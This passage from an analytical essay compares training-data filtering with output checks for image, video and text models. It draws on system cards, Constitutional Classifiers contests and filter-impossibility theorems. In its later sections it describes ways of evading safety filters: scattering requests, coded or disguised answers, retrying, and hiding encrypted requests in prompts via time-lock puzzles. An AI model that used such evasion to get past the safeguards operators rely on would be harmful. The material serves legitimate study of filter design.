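They also tested whether removing memorised photos lowers accuracy more than removing others. In ImageNet, a larger collection, about 32% of the photos had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. A classifier can therefore lose a third of its training photos with little effect on its average accuracy, because most photos resemble others in the collection.

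The memorised photos were a mix of useful rare cases, ambiguous pictures and labelling mistakes. A filter with a low threshold may delete a disproportionate number of the useful ones, since detectors are often least reliable on unusual pictures. Feldman and Zhang warn that techniques that limit memorisation will hurt under-represented groups most. Deletion isn't such a technique, but a filter that removes several of the few pictures of a small group would probably have a similar effect.

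Deleting near-duplicate training data can even improve quality slightly. OpenAI found that an earlier model sometimes reproduced training pictures, nearly always ones with many near-copies. It removed the near-copies, almost a quarter of all the images. Because it worried that this would reduce quality, it trained two models with identical settings, one with the near-copies and one without. People slightly preferred the pictures from the model trained without them.

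### Deleting toxic text

A language model that has read little abuse may also be worse at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models on differently filtered versions of C4. They started with a version that had not been filtered with the word list, scored each document with Perspective, a classifier for toxic comments, and deleted those that scored above a threshold. They then fine-tuned each model on the test tasks before comparing it with a model trained on the full data.

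The table shows the changes relative to the model trained on everything.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Delete scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Delete scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Delete scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
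| Delete scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4 word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not given |
| Delete the least toxic text instead | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, with an apparently small loss in other abilities. The recognition score is an average of four tests, which obscures that most of the loss fell on two of them. Accuracy on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. On the hardest round of an adversarial hate-speech test, it fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, a drop that a company would notice if it also wanted to use the model to moderate a forum.

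The word list reduced toxic output about as much as the classifier did at a threshold of 0.7, but it deleted 21% of the data instead of 14%. On the Pile, a collection of books, papers, code and web pages, the list deleted 29% of the data, while the classifier deleted only 19% for nearly the same effect. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, Perspective, because Longpre and colleagues also used it to measure toxic output.

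They caution that the lower question-answering scores may simply reflect having less training data, but another of their experiments makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Deleting text that a different classifier rated as low quality left 73% of the data and improved question answering by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter left 76% and lowered it by 2.0%. The difference must lie partly in which text each filter deleted.

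Toxic documents tended to be longer and to score higher for quality. Books are the clearest case. They contain more swearing and sex than most of the Pile but are also well written. When Longpre and colleagues left out the books, which made up only 7% of the data, question-answering performance fell by 2.7%. A toxicity filter probably does some of the same damage by deleting good prose along with the abuse. Training another model on a random 76% of C4 would show how much of the loss comes from having less data.

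### Adding toxic text on purpose

If a model needs some toxic text to recognise toxicity, including more of it might also make the model easier to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text instead of deleting it. They trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, and others on the same text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up 5% to 25% of the combined text. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so a shortage of it can't explain the results.

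The researchers then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. Some methods trained it further, either on good answers (fine-tuning) or on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). Another, called steering, pushed the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity as it generated text. The table compares the model trained without 4chan with the one trained on 10% 4chan data, using a toxicity score from 0 to 100. The first two columns of scores come from ToxiGen prompts and the last two from unfinished sentences that tend to produce toxic endings.

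| Correction | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Sentences, clean data | Sentences, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

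Without correction, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With any of these corrections it was less toxic, though only very slightly after ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit of steering peaked at 10% 4chan data and shrank when the researchers added more.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It represents each one roughly as a direction in its internal activity, and since it has far more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other,

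*E*<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>|,

where each *v* is a vector of length 1. In a toy model with only four dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity has a more distinct direction, developers should be able to suppress it with less effect on everything else.

The results only partly support this explanation. Weak steering reduced toxicity far more in the 4chan model, and it barely affected how well either model predicted ordinary web text. But strong steering damaged general ability more in the 4chan model, which supposedly had the clearer concept. Its prediction loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88.

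Anyone who downloads the weights can also leave out the steering or the instruction, and will then have a more toxic model than one trained on clean data.

Toxicity may also be a special case, because judging whether a sentence is abusive takes some familiarity with abuse. In Rathi and Radford's refusal tests, deleting medical documents made results worse, as Li and colleagues' argument would predict, but deleting medical tokens improved them. Apparently, a model doesn't always have to know a subject well to learn to refuse questions about it.

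### Measuring the loss

Concept erasure offers some indirect evidence about where deletion is likely to do damage. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, used five methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then asked for similar ones, such as a tiger after erasing "cat". An automatic classifier recognised the similar objects in 85% of pictures before erasure and in 64% to 83% afterwards, depending on the method. For artists with similar styles, the figure fell from 69% to between 23% and 61%. The least damaging method was also the least thorough, leaving the erased object recognisable in 42% of pictures. Deletion may do much less harm to similar concepts, because a model trained without pictures of cats could still learn tigers from pictures of tigers, whereas erasure can disturb anything that depends on the weights it edits.

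Tests on unrelated prompts can miss this kind of damage. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) evaluated eleven erasure methods and found that almost all had little effect on unrelated concepts. A developer who checked only general captions might conclude that erasure was nearly harmless, even if the model could no longer draw a tiger.

This is easy to overlook in an average score. If a concept appears in a share *q* of the test prompts, and the model's success rate on it falls by *d*, the average falls by only *q* × *d*. For example, if one prompt in a thousand mentions a playground, a model that goes from drawing every playground correctly to drawing none loses a tenth of a percentage point overall. Developers therefore need separate tests for the concepts that deletion is most likely to harm.

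They can find many of these by counting caption words before and after deletion, as OpenAI did with "woman" and "man". The count took a few minutes on OpenAI's computing cluster for hundreds of millions of images. The words whose frequency falls most are good candidates for testing. Captions leave out much of what pictures show, so this won't find everything, and someone should also look through a sample of the deleted images.

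Each concept needs enough pictures. If a model draws a concept correctly about 80% of the time, and a tester generates 50 pictures from each of two models, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.08.

Such a test could easily miss a real drop of 10 percentage points. With 500 pictures from each model, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect a drop of that size in most cases.

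Models compared to measure the effect of deletion should differ only in the deletion. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI changed the filter and the text encoder together, and outsiders still can't fully separate the effects. Hong et al. (2024) similarly noted that it was unclear how CLIP filtering, which discards web images that match their captions poorly, affects image models trained on the remaining data.

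A developer who deletes training data has to decide what replaces it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of examples, so their comparison shows the effect of training on different text. A developer with no spare data would have to train on less or repeat what remains, and might see a larger loss of quality. A third model, trained after deleting the same amount at random, would show how much of that loss comes from having less data and how much from losing that particular material.

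Training each model more than once also helps, because two runs on the same data give slightly different results. Feldman and Zhang repeated their CIFAR-100 comparison 100 times. Overall accuracy varied by about a quarter of a percentage point between runs, but accuracy on the 888 dependent photos varied by nearly one and a half points. A developer who can train each model only once should therefore be more cautious about a small change in the results for a single concept than about the same change in the average.

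## Whether output checks do better

An output check leaves the training data and the model's weights alone, so it can't make an image model worse at drawing playgrounds or a language model worse at recognising abuse. Its drawbacks affect individual requests instead. The operator has to generate an output before refusing it, the user may have to wait, and some harmless outputs are blocked. These drawbacks are justified only if the check catches things that a check on the prompt would miss.

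### Checking a picture

The checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 is simple enough to follow step by step. After the model generates a picture, CLIP turns the picture into an embedding. The checker compares this embedding with 17 fixed ones, each of which represents an unwanted concept, and blocks the picture if

sim(*v*, *c*<sub>j</sub>) − τ<sub>j</sub> + *a* > 0 for any concept *j*,

where *v* is the picture's embedding, *c*<sub>j</sub> is the concept's and τ<sub>j</sub> is the threshold for that concept. The adjustment *a* is normally 0, and raising it makes the whole filter stricter. The software also compares the picture with a separate set of "special care" concepts. If one of those matches, *a* rises to 0.01, so the picture faces a slightly stricter test against the other 17.

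The checker replaces a blocked picture with a black square. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, describes getting one for a harmless picture of dolphins. She couldn't look up the reason because the developers had published the 17 embeddings without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues (2022), whose paper she discusses, reverse-engineered the words and found that they were sexual. The checker would therefore let a bloody picture through unless it happened to resemble one of the sexual concepts.

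This is still a list, but of meanings instead of spellings. Later services use classifiers trained on many examples, and some add a model that reasons about the image. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a reasoning monitor that the company trained to apply its written policies to finished pictures. Such a monitor can handle rules that no single embedding captures, such as one that allows a hateful symbol in a history lesson but not in a recruitment poster, though it takes more computing power than 17 comparisons.

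### Checking video and text

A video filter usually looks at a sample of the frames. For child safety, OpenAI scanned two frames per second of the first Sora's output and blocked the whole video if the filter judged it unsafe. For deceptive election content it scanned one frame per second. If a filter looks at *s* evenly spaced frames per second, and something unwanted is visible for *t* seconds, the chance that at least one sampled frame shows it is

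min(1, *s* × *t*).

Sampling a video at two frames per second catches anything visible for at least half a second, but has only a 20% chance of catching a flash that lasts a tenth of a second.

Checking more frames also increases the chance of a false alarm. A 20-second video, the longest that Sora made, gives 40 frames at this rate. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless frame in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would block 3.9% of harmless videos. The true figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and the filter tends to classify them the same way.

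Single frames also leave out the sound and much of the action. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), Sora 2's filters also check a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. A transcript records spoken words but probably not the tone of voice, and it may omit a tune entirely.

Text is different because people usually read an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter can hold back the answer until it has checked all of it, or it can score the answer as the model writes and cut it off when the score gets too high. The second method shortens the wait, but the user may read the opening before the filter cuts the answer off.

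Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a very cheap way for Anthropic to do this scoring. Their linear probe reuses numbers that the language model has already computed while writing. At each token *t* it calculates

*z*<sub>t</sub> = *w* · *ψ*<sub>t</sub> + *b*,

where *ψ*<sub>t</sub> describes the model's internal activity at that token, and training sets the values of *w* and *b*. The function 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) then converts the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

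A single odd token could produce a high score by accident. During training, the researchers therefore average the scores over the last *M* tokens:

*z̄*<sub>t</sub> = (*z*<sub>t</sub> + *z*<sub>t−1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>t−M+1</sub>) / *M*.

Suppose one token in a 16-token window scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4. A score of 8 alone corresponds to a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the window's average score is −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%.

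### Rewording and retrying

Because an output filter judges the result, rewording a prompt is not enough to evade it. Let *B* be the set of outputs that the filter blocks. For a prompt *x*, its miss rate is

P(output not in *B* | output unwanted, prompt *x*),

so the wording of *x* matters only through the outputs it leads to. To get past the output filter, the user has to change the result as well as the request, and the changed result may be worth less.

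Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss for text. They gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in disguised form and had it disguise its answers too, as people had done to get past Anthropic's earlier filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with another. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

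Retrying is a bigger problem for output filters than rewording. A word list gives the same prompt the same verdict every time, but an image model draws a new picture on each attempt, and the filter may be wrong about any of them. If a prompt produces the unwanted picture with probability *p*, and the filter misses such pictures with probability *m*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

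1 − (1 − *pm*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* at 50% and *m* at 5%, this comes to 2.5% for one attempt and 40% for twenty. The formula assumes the filter's errors are independent, but a filter that recognises a character reliably may catch all twenty. A long run of blocked pictures also gives the operator a reason to review the account.

Honest users can retry too. Stable Diffusion's instructions for users whose images were wrongly replaced with a black square were to adjust the prompt or use a different seed, the number that determines the random noise the model starts from.

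### What a late check costs

An output filter discards outputs that the operator has already paid to generate. In the test of Images 2.0 described below, OpenAI's check on finished pictures would have discarded at least 598 of 3,112, or 19%. The prompts in that test were meant to cause trouble, so the waste in ordinary use would be far smaller. Refusing obvious cases at the prompt still saves the operator money, even if the output filter would have caught them.

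Delay matters less for slow generators. Sora took at least a few seconds to make a video, and OpenAI used that time to run some of its slower checks without making users wait longer. This works only for material a filter can examine before the video is ready, which excludes the last frame.

For text, the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the pair increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. That is about one extra refusal per 260 harmless questions, or roughly one a month for someone who asks ten a day.

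### Two checks on the same pictures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of prompt and output checks. The company wrote prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules and let the model generate 3,112 pictures. An automated grader judged each one ten times, and by consensus 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of these pictures each check would have caught by itself.

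OpenAI repeated the test in thinking mode, where the model reasons about a request before drawing. In this mode, many of the bad requests produced harmless pictures, so OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough violations and got 464 among 6,944 pictures. The middle rows of the table follow from OpenAI's totals by subtraction.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
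| Caught by both checks | 469 (68.5%) | 173 (37.3%) |
| Caught only by the picture check | 129 (18.8%) | 184 (39.7%) |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Detection rate of the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Detection rate of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |

The picture check did better in both modes, and by a wide margin in thinking mode. The comparison is more informative than most because every prompt had produced an unwanted picture, so each prompt belonged to *M* in the notation used for word lists.

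Neither check made the other redundant. If their errors were independent, together they would catch

*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>),

which is 97.1% in standard mode and 88.0% in thinking mode. The actual figures were 96.1% and 87.5%, so the two checks mostly missed different pictures. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 that the picture check had missed.

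Although detection rates were lower in thinking mode, unwanted pictures that both checks missed made up about the same share of all pictures generated, 0.84% compared with 0.87% in standard mode. Thinking mode produced far fewer violations, and those that remained were probably subtler. A filter's detection rate therefore depends on what earlier safeguards have removed, so comparing rates from different services is risky.

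OpenAI's figures don't include how many harmless pictures each check would have blocked, so the picture check may have caught more only because OpenAI set it to be stricter. The choice of the 685 pictures may also favour the picture check. If the grader and the picture check make similar mistakes, they will often miss the same bad pictures, and any picture the grader misses is left out of the count.

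### Where the figures stop short

OpenAI's other system cards don't fill this gap. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports only the results after all filters had acted. The main version of Images 2.5 showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same test. The difference was not statistically significant.

The results by category are more useful. Of the prompts for sexual content that were either blocked or produced an unsafe picture, the filters blocked 99.4%. For prompts about crimes and other wrongdoing, they blocked 78%. The second figure is rough because it is consistent with a sample of only 32 prompts, 25 blocked and seven missed. But a gap in this direction makes sense, because nudity is visible in a picture, while a diagram of a lock doesn't show whether it is meant for a locksmith or a burglar.

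The GPT-4o document reports how prompt blocking and output blocking performed together, and what happened when OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests before they reached the image generator.

| Test prompts | Unsafe results: filters only | Unsafe results: with chat refusals | Wrongful refusals: filters only | Wrongful refusals: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
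| Written by software | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Modelled on real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, the extra check on the request removed about a third of the remaining unsafe results and more than doubled the wrongful refusals. It made little difference to either on prompts modelled on real use. Such a check may therefore add little once other filters are in place, but the table can't show how much of the original protection came from checking pictures.

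The first Sora card's two detection rates for nudity don't separate the stages either, because the second rate includes everything that either stage stopped. The difference between the rates amounts to less than one video, and the input filters had left the output filters almost nothing to catch. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how an output filter would have done by itself.

For Sora 2, OpenAI tested only the output stage. It generated videos with a version of the model that did not refuse requests, then ran the filters on them.

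| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

These results show that an output filter can catch nearly every unsafe video in a test while blocking a few per cent of harmless ones. The self-harm filter caught the largest share of unsafe videos and also blocked the largest share of harmless ones, as we would expect if OpenAI had set a lower threshold for blocking that subject. Without matching figures for the prompt filter, nobody outside the company can tell whether checking the prompt would have done as well.

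On a popular service, a few per cent is also a lot of harmless videos to block. If one video in a thousand were unsafe and the rates for violence applied, the filter would block about 32 harmless videos for every unsafe one. Word lists have the same problem when their targets are rare, and in both cases matches can be sent to a second check.

### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system checked the prompt with one classifier and the answer with another. The company used written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to generate training examples for both classifiers. In a public contest, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer most of a set of forbidden questions.

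Further testing by Cunningham and colleagues showed why checking the prompt and the answer separately leaves a gap. A user can scatter a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking prompt so that the input classifier flags no part of it. The user can also ask for the answer in a code that the prompt explains, and a classifier that sees only the answer may then label it harmless.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then rereads the prompt and answer together after each batch of tokens the model writes. A request split into scattered pieces often becomes obvious once the model starts to reassemble it, and a coded answer makes sense when read with the prompt that set up the code.

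They compared this system with the old pair of classifiers in a contest. They set both to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with an AI model, so that neither could win by refusing more. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it drew answers at least half as complete as an unprotected model's.

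| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries by participants | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Hours to find such an attack | 27 on average | 100 |

The exchange classifier had less than half the rate of vulnerabilities, but its rate is based on only two. If the systems were equally strong and each query were equally likely to reveal a weakness, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The classifiers also protected different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect that to matter much, since earlier work found that a system's strength depends largely on its classifier.

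The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check the answers, so it needed about 50% more compute than the old pair. Part of its success could come from that model's greater ability rather than from seeing the prompt. A fairer test would use a model of the same size for the old output classifier.

To reduce the cost, the researchers added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the larger one. With newer models and other improvements, this cost less than a fifth as much, and participants found vulnerabilities at about the same rate. Adding linear probes made the final system 40 times cheaper than the first exchange classifier and reduced refusals to 0.05% of real traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, experts working outside the contest had found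 universal jailbreaks for the version without probes, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

OpenAI also checks inputs and outputs together. One of Sora's filters was a language model that received the uploads, the prompt and the output. For Images 2.5, the company analyses an uploaded picture with the prompt, because a picture and a prompt that are each harmless alone can produce a malicious edit when combined.

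These systems make it harder to tell whether output checks beat input checks, because a single classifier now checks both the prompt and the answer. Anthropic's comparison shows a probable advantage for judging the two together, with refusal rates matched on a common set of chats. It doesn't show how much the classifier learned from the prompt and how much from the answer.

### Harm that the output doesn't show

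An output filter checks the finished image but can still miss unsafe content. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tested five open image generators with unsafe prompts, some specific to a particular culture and others, used as controls, that were easier to recognise. All five generators shared one prompt filter, and each also had its own image filter. Every filter let through more than 90% of both groups. The prompt filter let through 98.9% of the culture-specific prompts and 92.1% of the controls. The image filters let through between 95.0% and 98.9% of the culture-specific prompts and between 91.4% and 97.1% of the controls. They were therefore slightly better or no better than the prompt filter on the culture-specific prompts, and often worse on the controls.

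In Zhang and colleagues' test, a word list stopped far more unwanted pictures than two image classifiers did, which supports the same conclusion. One classifier detected only nudity, though most of the 14 categories had nothing to do with it, and checking the output helps only if the filter can detect the kind of content that needs blocking.

False information may be even harder to catch. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) tested three input filters and three output filters, including a keyword list and two GPT-4o checkers, on requests for pictures that look harmless but present something untrue. The filters generally stopped few of them. An invented notice on official-looking paper contains no nudity or blood, and a filter can't tell that it is false without checking the facts.

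An output filter can stop a language model from copying its training text word for word by blocking any answer that contains a long enough exact match. Ippolito and colleagues (2022) built a filter that reliably prevented exact copies, but their model still produced near copies. For example, if a filter blocks every run of ten words found in the training data, a passage with every tenth word changed can get through, even though 90% of it is the same. The filter could also block close matches, but it would then block more quotations, recipes and legal phrases that many documents share.

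Exact matching on output applies a word list to the answer instead of the prompt, so it still can't tell apart two people with the same name or recognise one person under another description. The list of names that stopped ChatGPT in late 2024 probably worked this way, since answers could break off when a listed name came up. Such a list would let through a false claim about Brian Hood if the answer called him only "the mayor".

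People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out even a good output filter. Boykis notes that the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion came without the checker.

### Why a fast filter can fail

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some of these limits will remain even if developers train better filters. They prove that for certain language models no efficient prompt filter can work at all.

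Their main theorem concerns a filter that is much faster than the model it protects. This is the usual situation, because an operator with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. The filter may have learned from the model's answers to prompts it sent, but it can't inspect the model's weights. It also has to let nearly all harmless prompts through, or it could succeed by blocking everything.

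The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take little work to create but a long time to solve. The standard one asks for

*r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*,

the remainder after squaring *r* a total of *t* times and dividing by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers *p* and *q*. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and more computers don't help. The puzzle's creator can take a short cut by first reducing the exponent 2<sup>*t*</sup> to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

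For example, let *n* be 77, *r* be 2 and *t* be 10. Starting from 2, squaring ten times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, by 6 × 10, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculate 2<sup>4</sup>, which is also 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large *t*, this second method takes enormously less work.

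In the proof, a malicious user encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, producing what look like random digits. Language models normally use random numbers to pick each word, so the user has a model write an ordinary prompt using these digits instead. The prompt looks like any other, but its word choices encode the encrypted request. A specially built model can recover the digits from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out.

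The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If such puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, it can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. Its detection rate *d* on the malicious prompts must then be almost equal to its false-alarm rate *f* on innocent ones:

*d* ≈ *f*.

A filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts would catch about 1% of the malicious ones. The theorem requires innocent prompts to vary enough for the digits to fit in, so it wouldn't apply to a service that accepts only a few fixed requests.

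Two other theorems cover much more powerful filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the malicious user, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key of its own. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, as DALL·E's language model did. It shows that if a hidden watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can too.

These existence proofs show that some model defeats every fast filter, but Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct is contrived. Real image models don't solve cryptographic puzzles hidden in prompts. The theorems therefore don't predict how often any deployed filter fails, and they don't conflict with OpenAI's high detection rates. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, someone stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts that had seemed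 theoretical.

The scattered requests in Anthropic's tests are a milder case of the same imbalance, because the model could piece together what the input classifier had missed. But no cryptography protected those requests. The classifier could often recognise them once the model had begun to answer, and training a better classifier could help.

### The separate result on outputs

The theorem about outputs is stronger in one way, since it covers filters that run for longer than the model and check both the prompt and the answer. But its definition of harm is unusual. For any language model, Ball and colleagues construct another whose answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, along with a rule under which those answers are harmful. Applying the rule requires solving a puzzle hidden in the answer, which neither the filter nor the model has time to do. The rule stands in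 for real-world consequences, which may become clear only after someone acts on an answer.

Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a long business plan that saves money by quietly steering a company away from certain clients. The theorem has little bearing on whether a picture shows Ultraman, because anyone who knows the character would recognise him at once. It applies better to advice, computer code and scientific plans, where even an expert may be unable to judge the consequences by reading the output.

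They conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model and that a system's judgement has to be part of its intelligence. The theorems support a narrower claim, that no outside filter can guarantee safety for every possible model. They also don't rule out filters that use the model's internals. Anthropic's probes read the model's own activity, and Latent Guard reuses the image model's text encoder. If a model had to decode a hidden request before acting on it, that activity might contain some trace of the request, though the theorems don't establish whether a probe would find it. A company that runs its own model can try such filters. Tab's operator relied on another firm's model and could check only the prompts and pictures.
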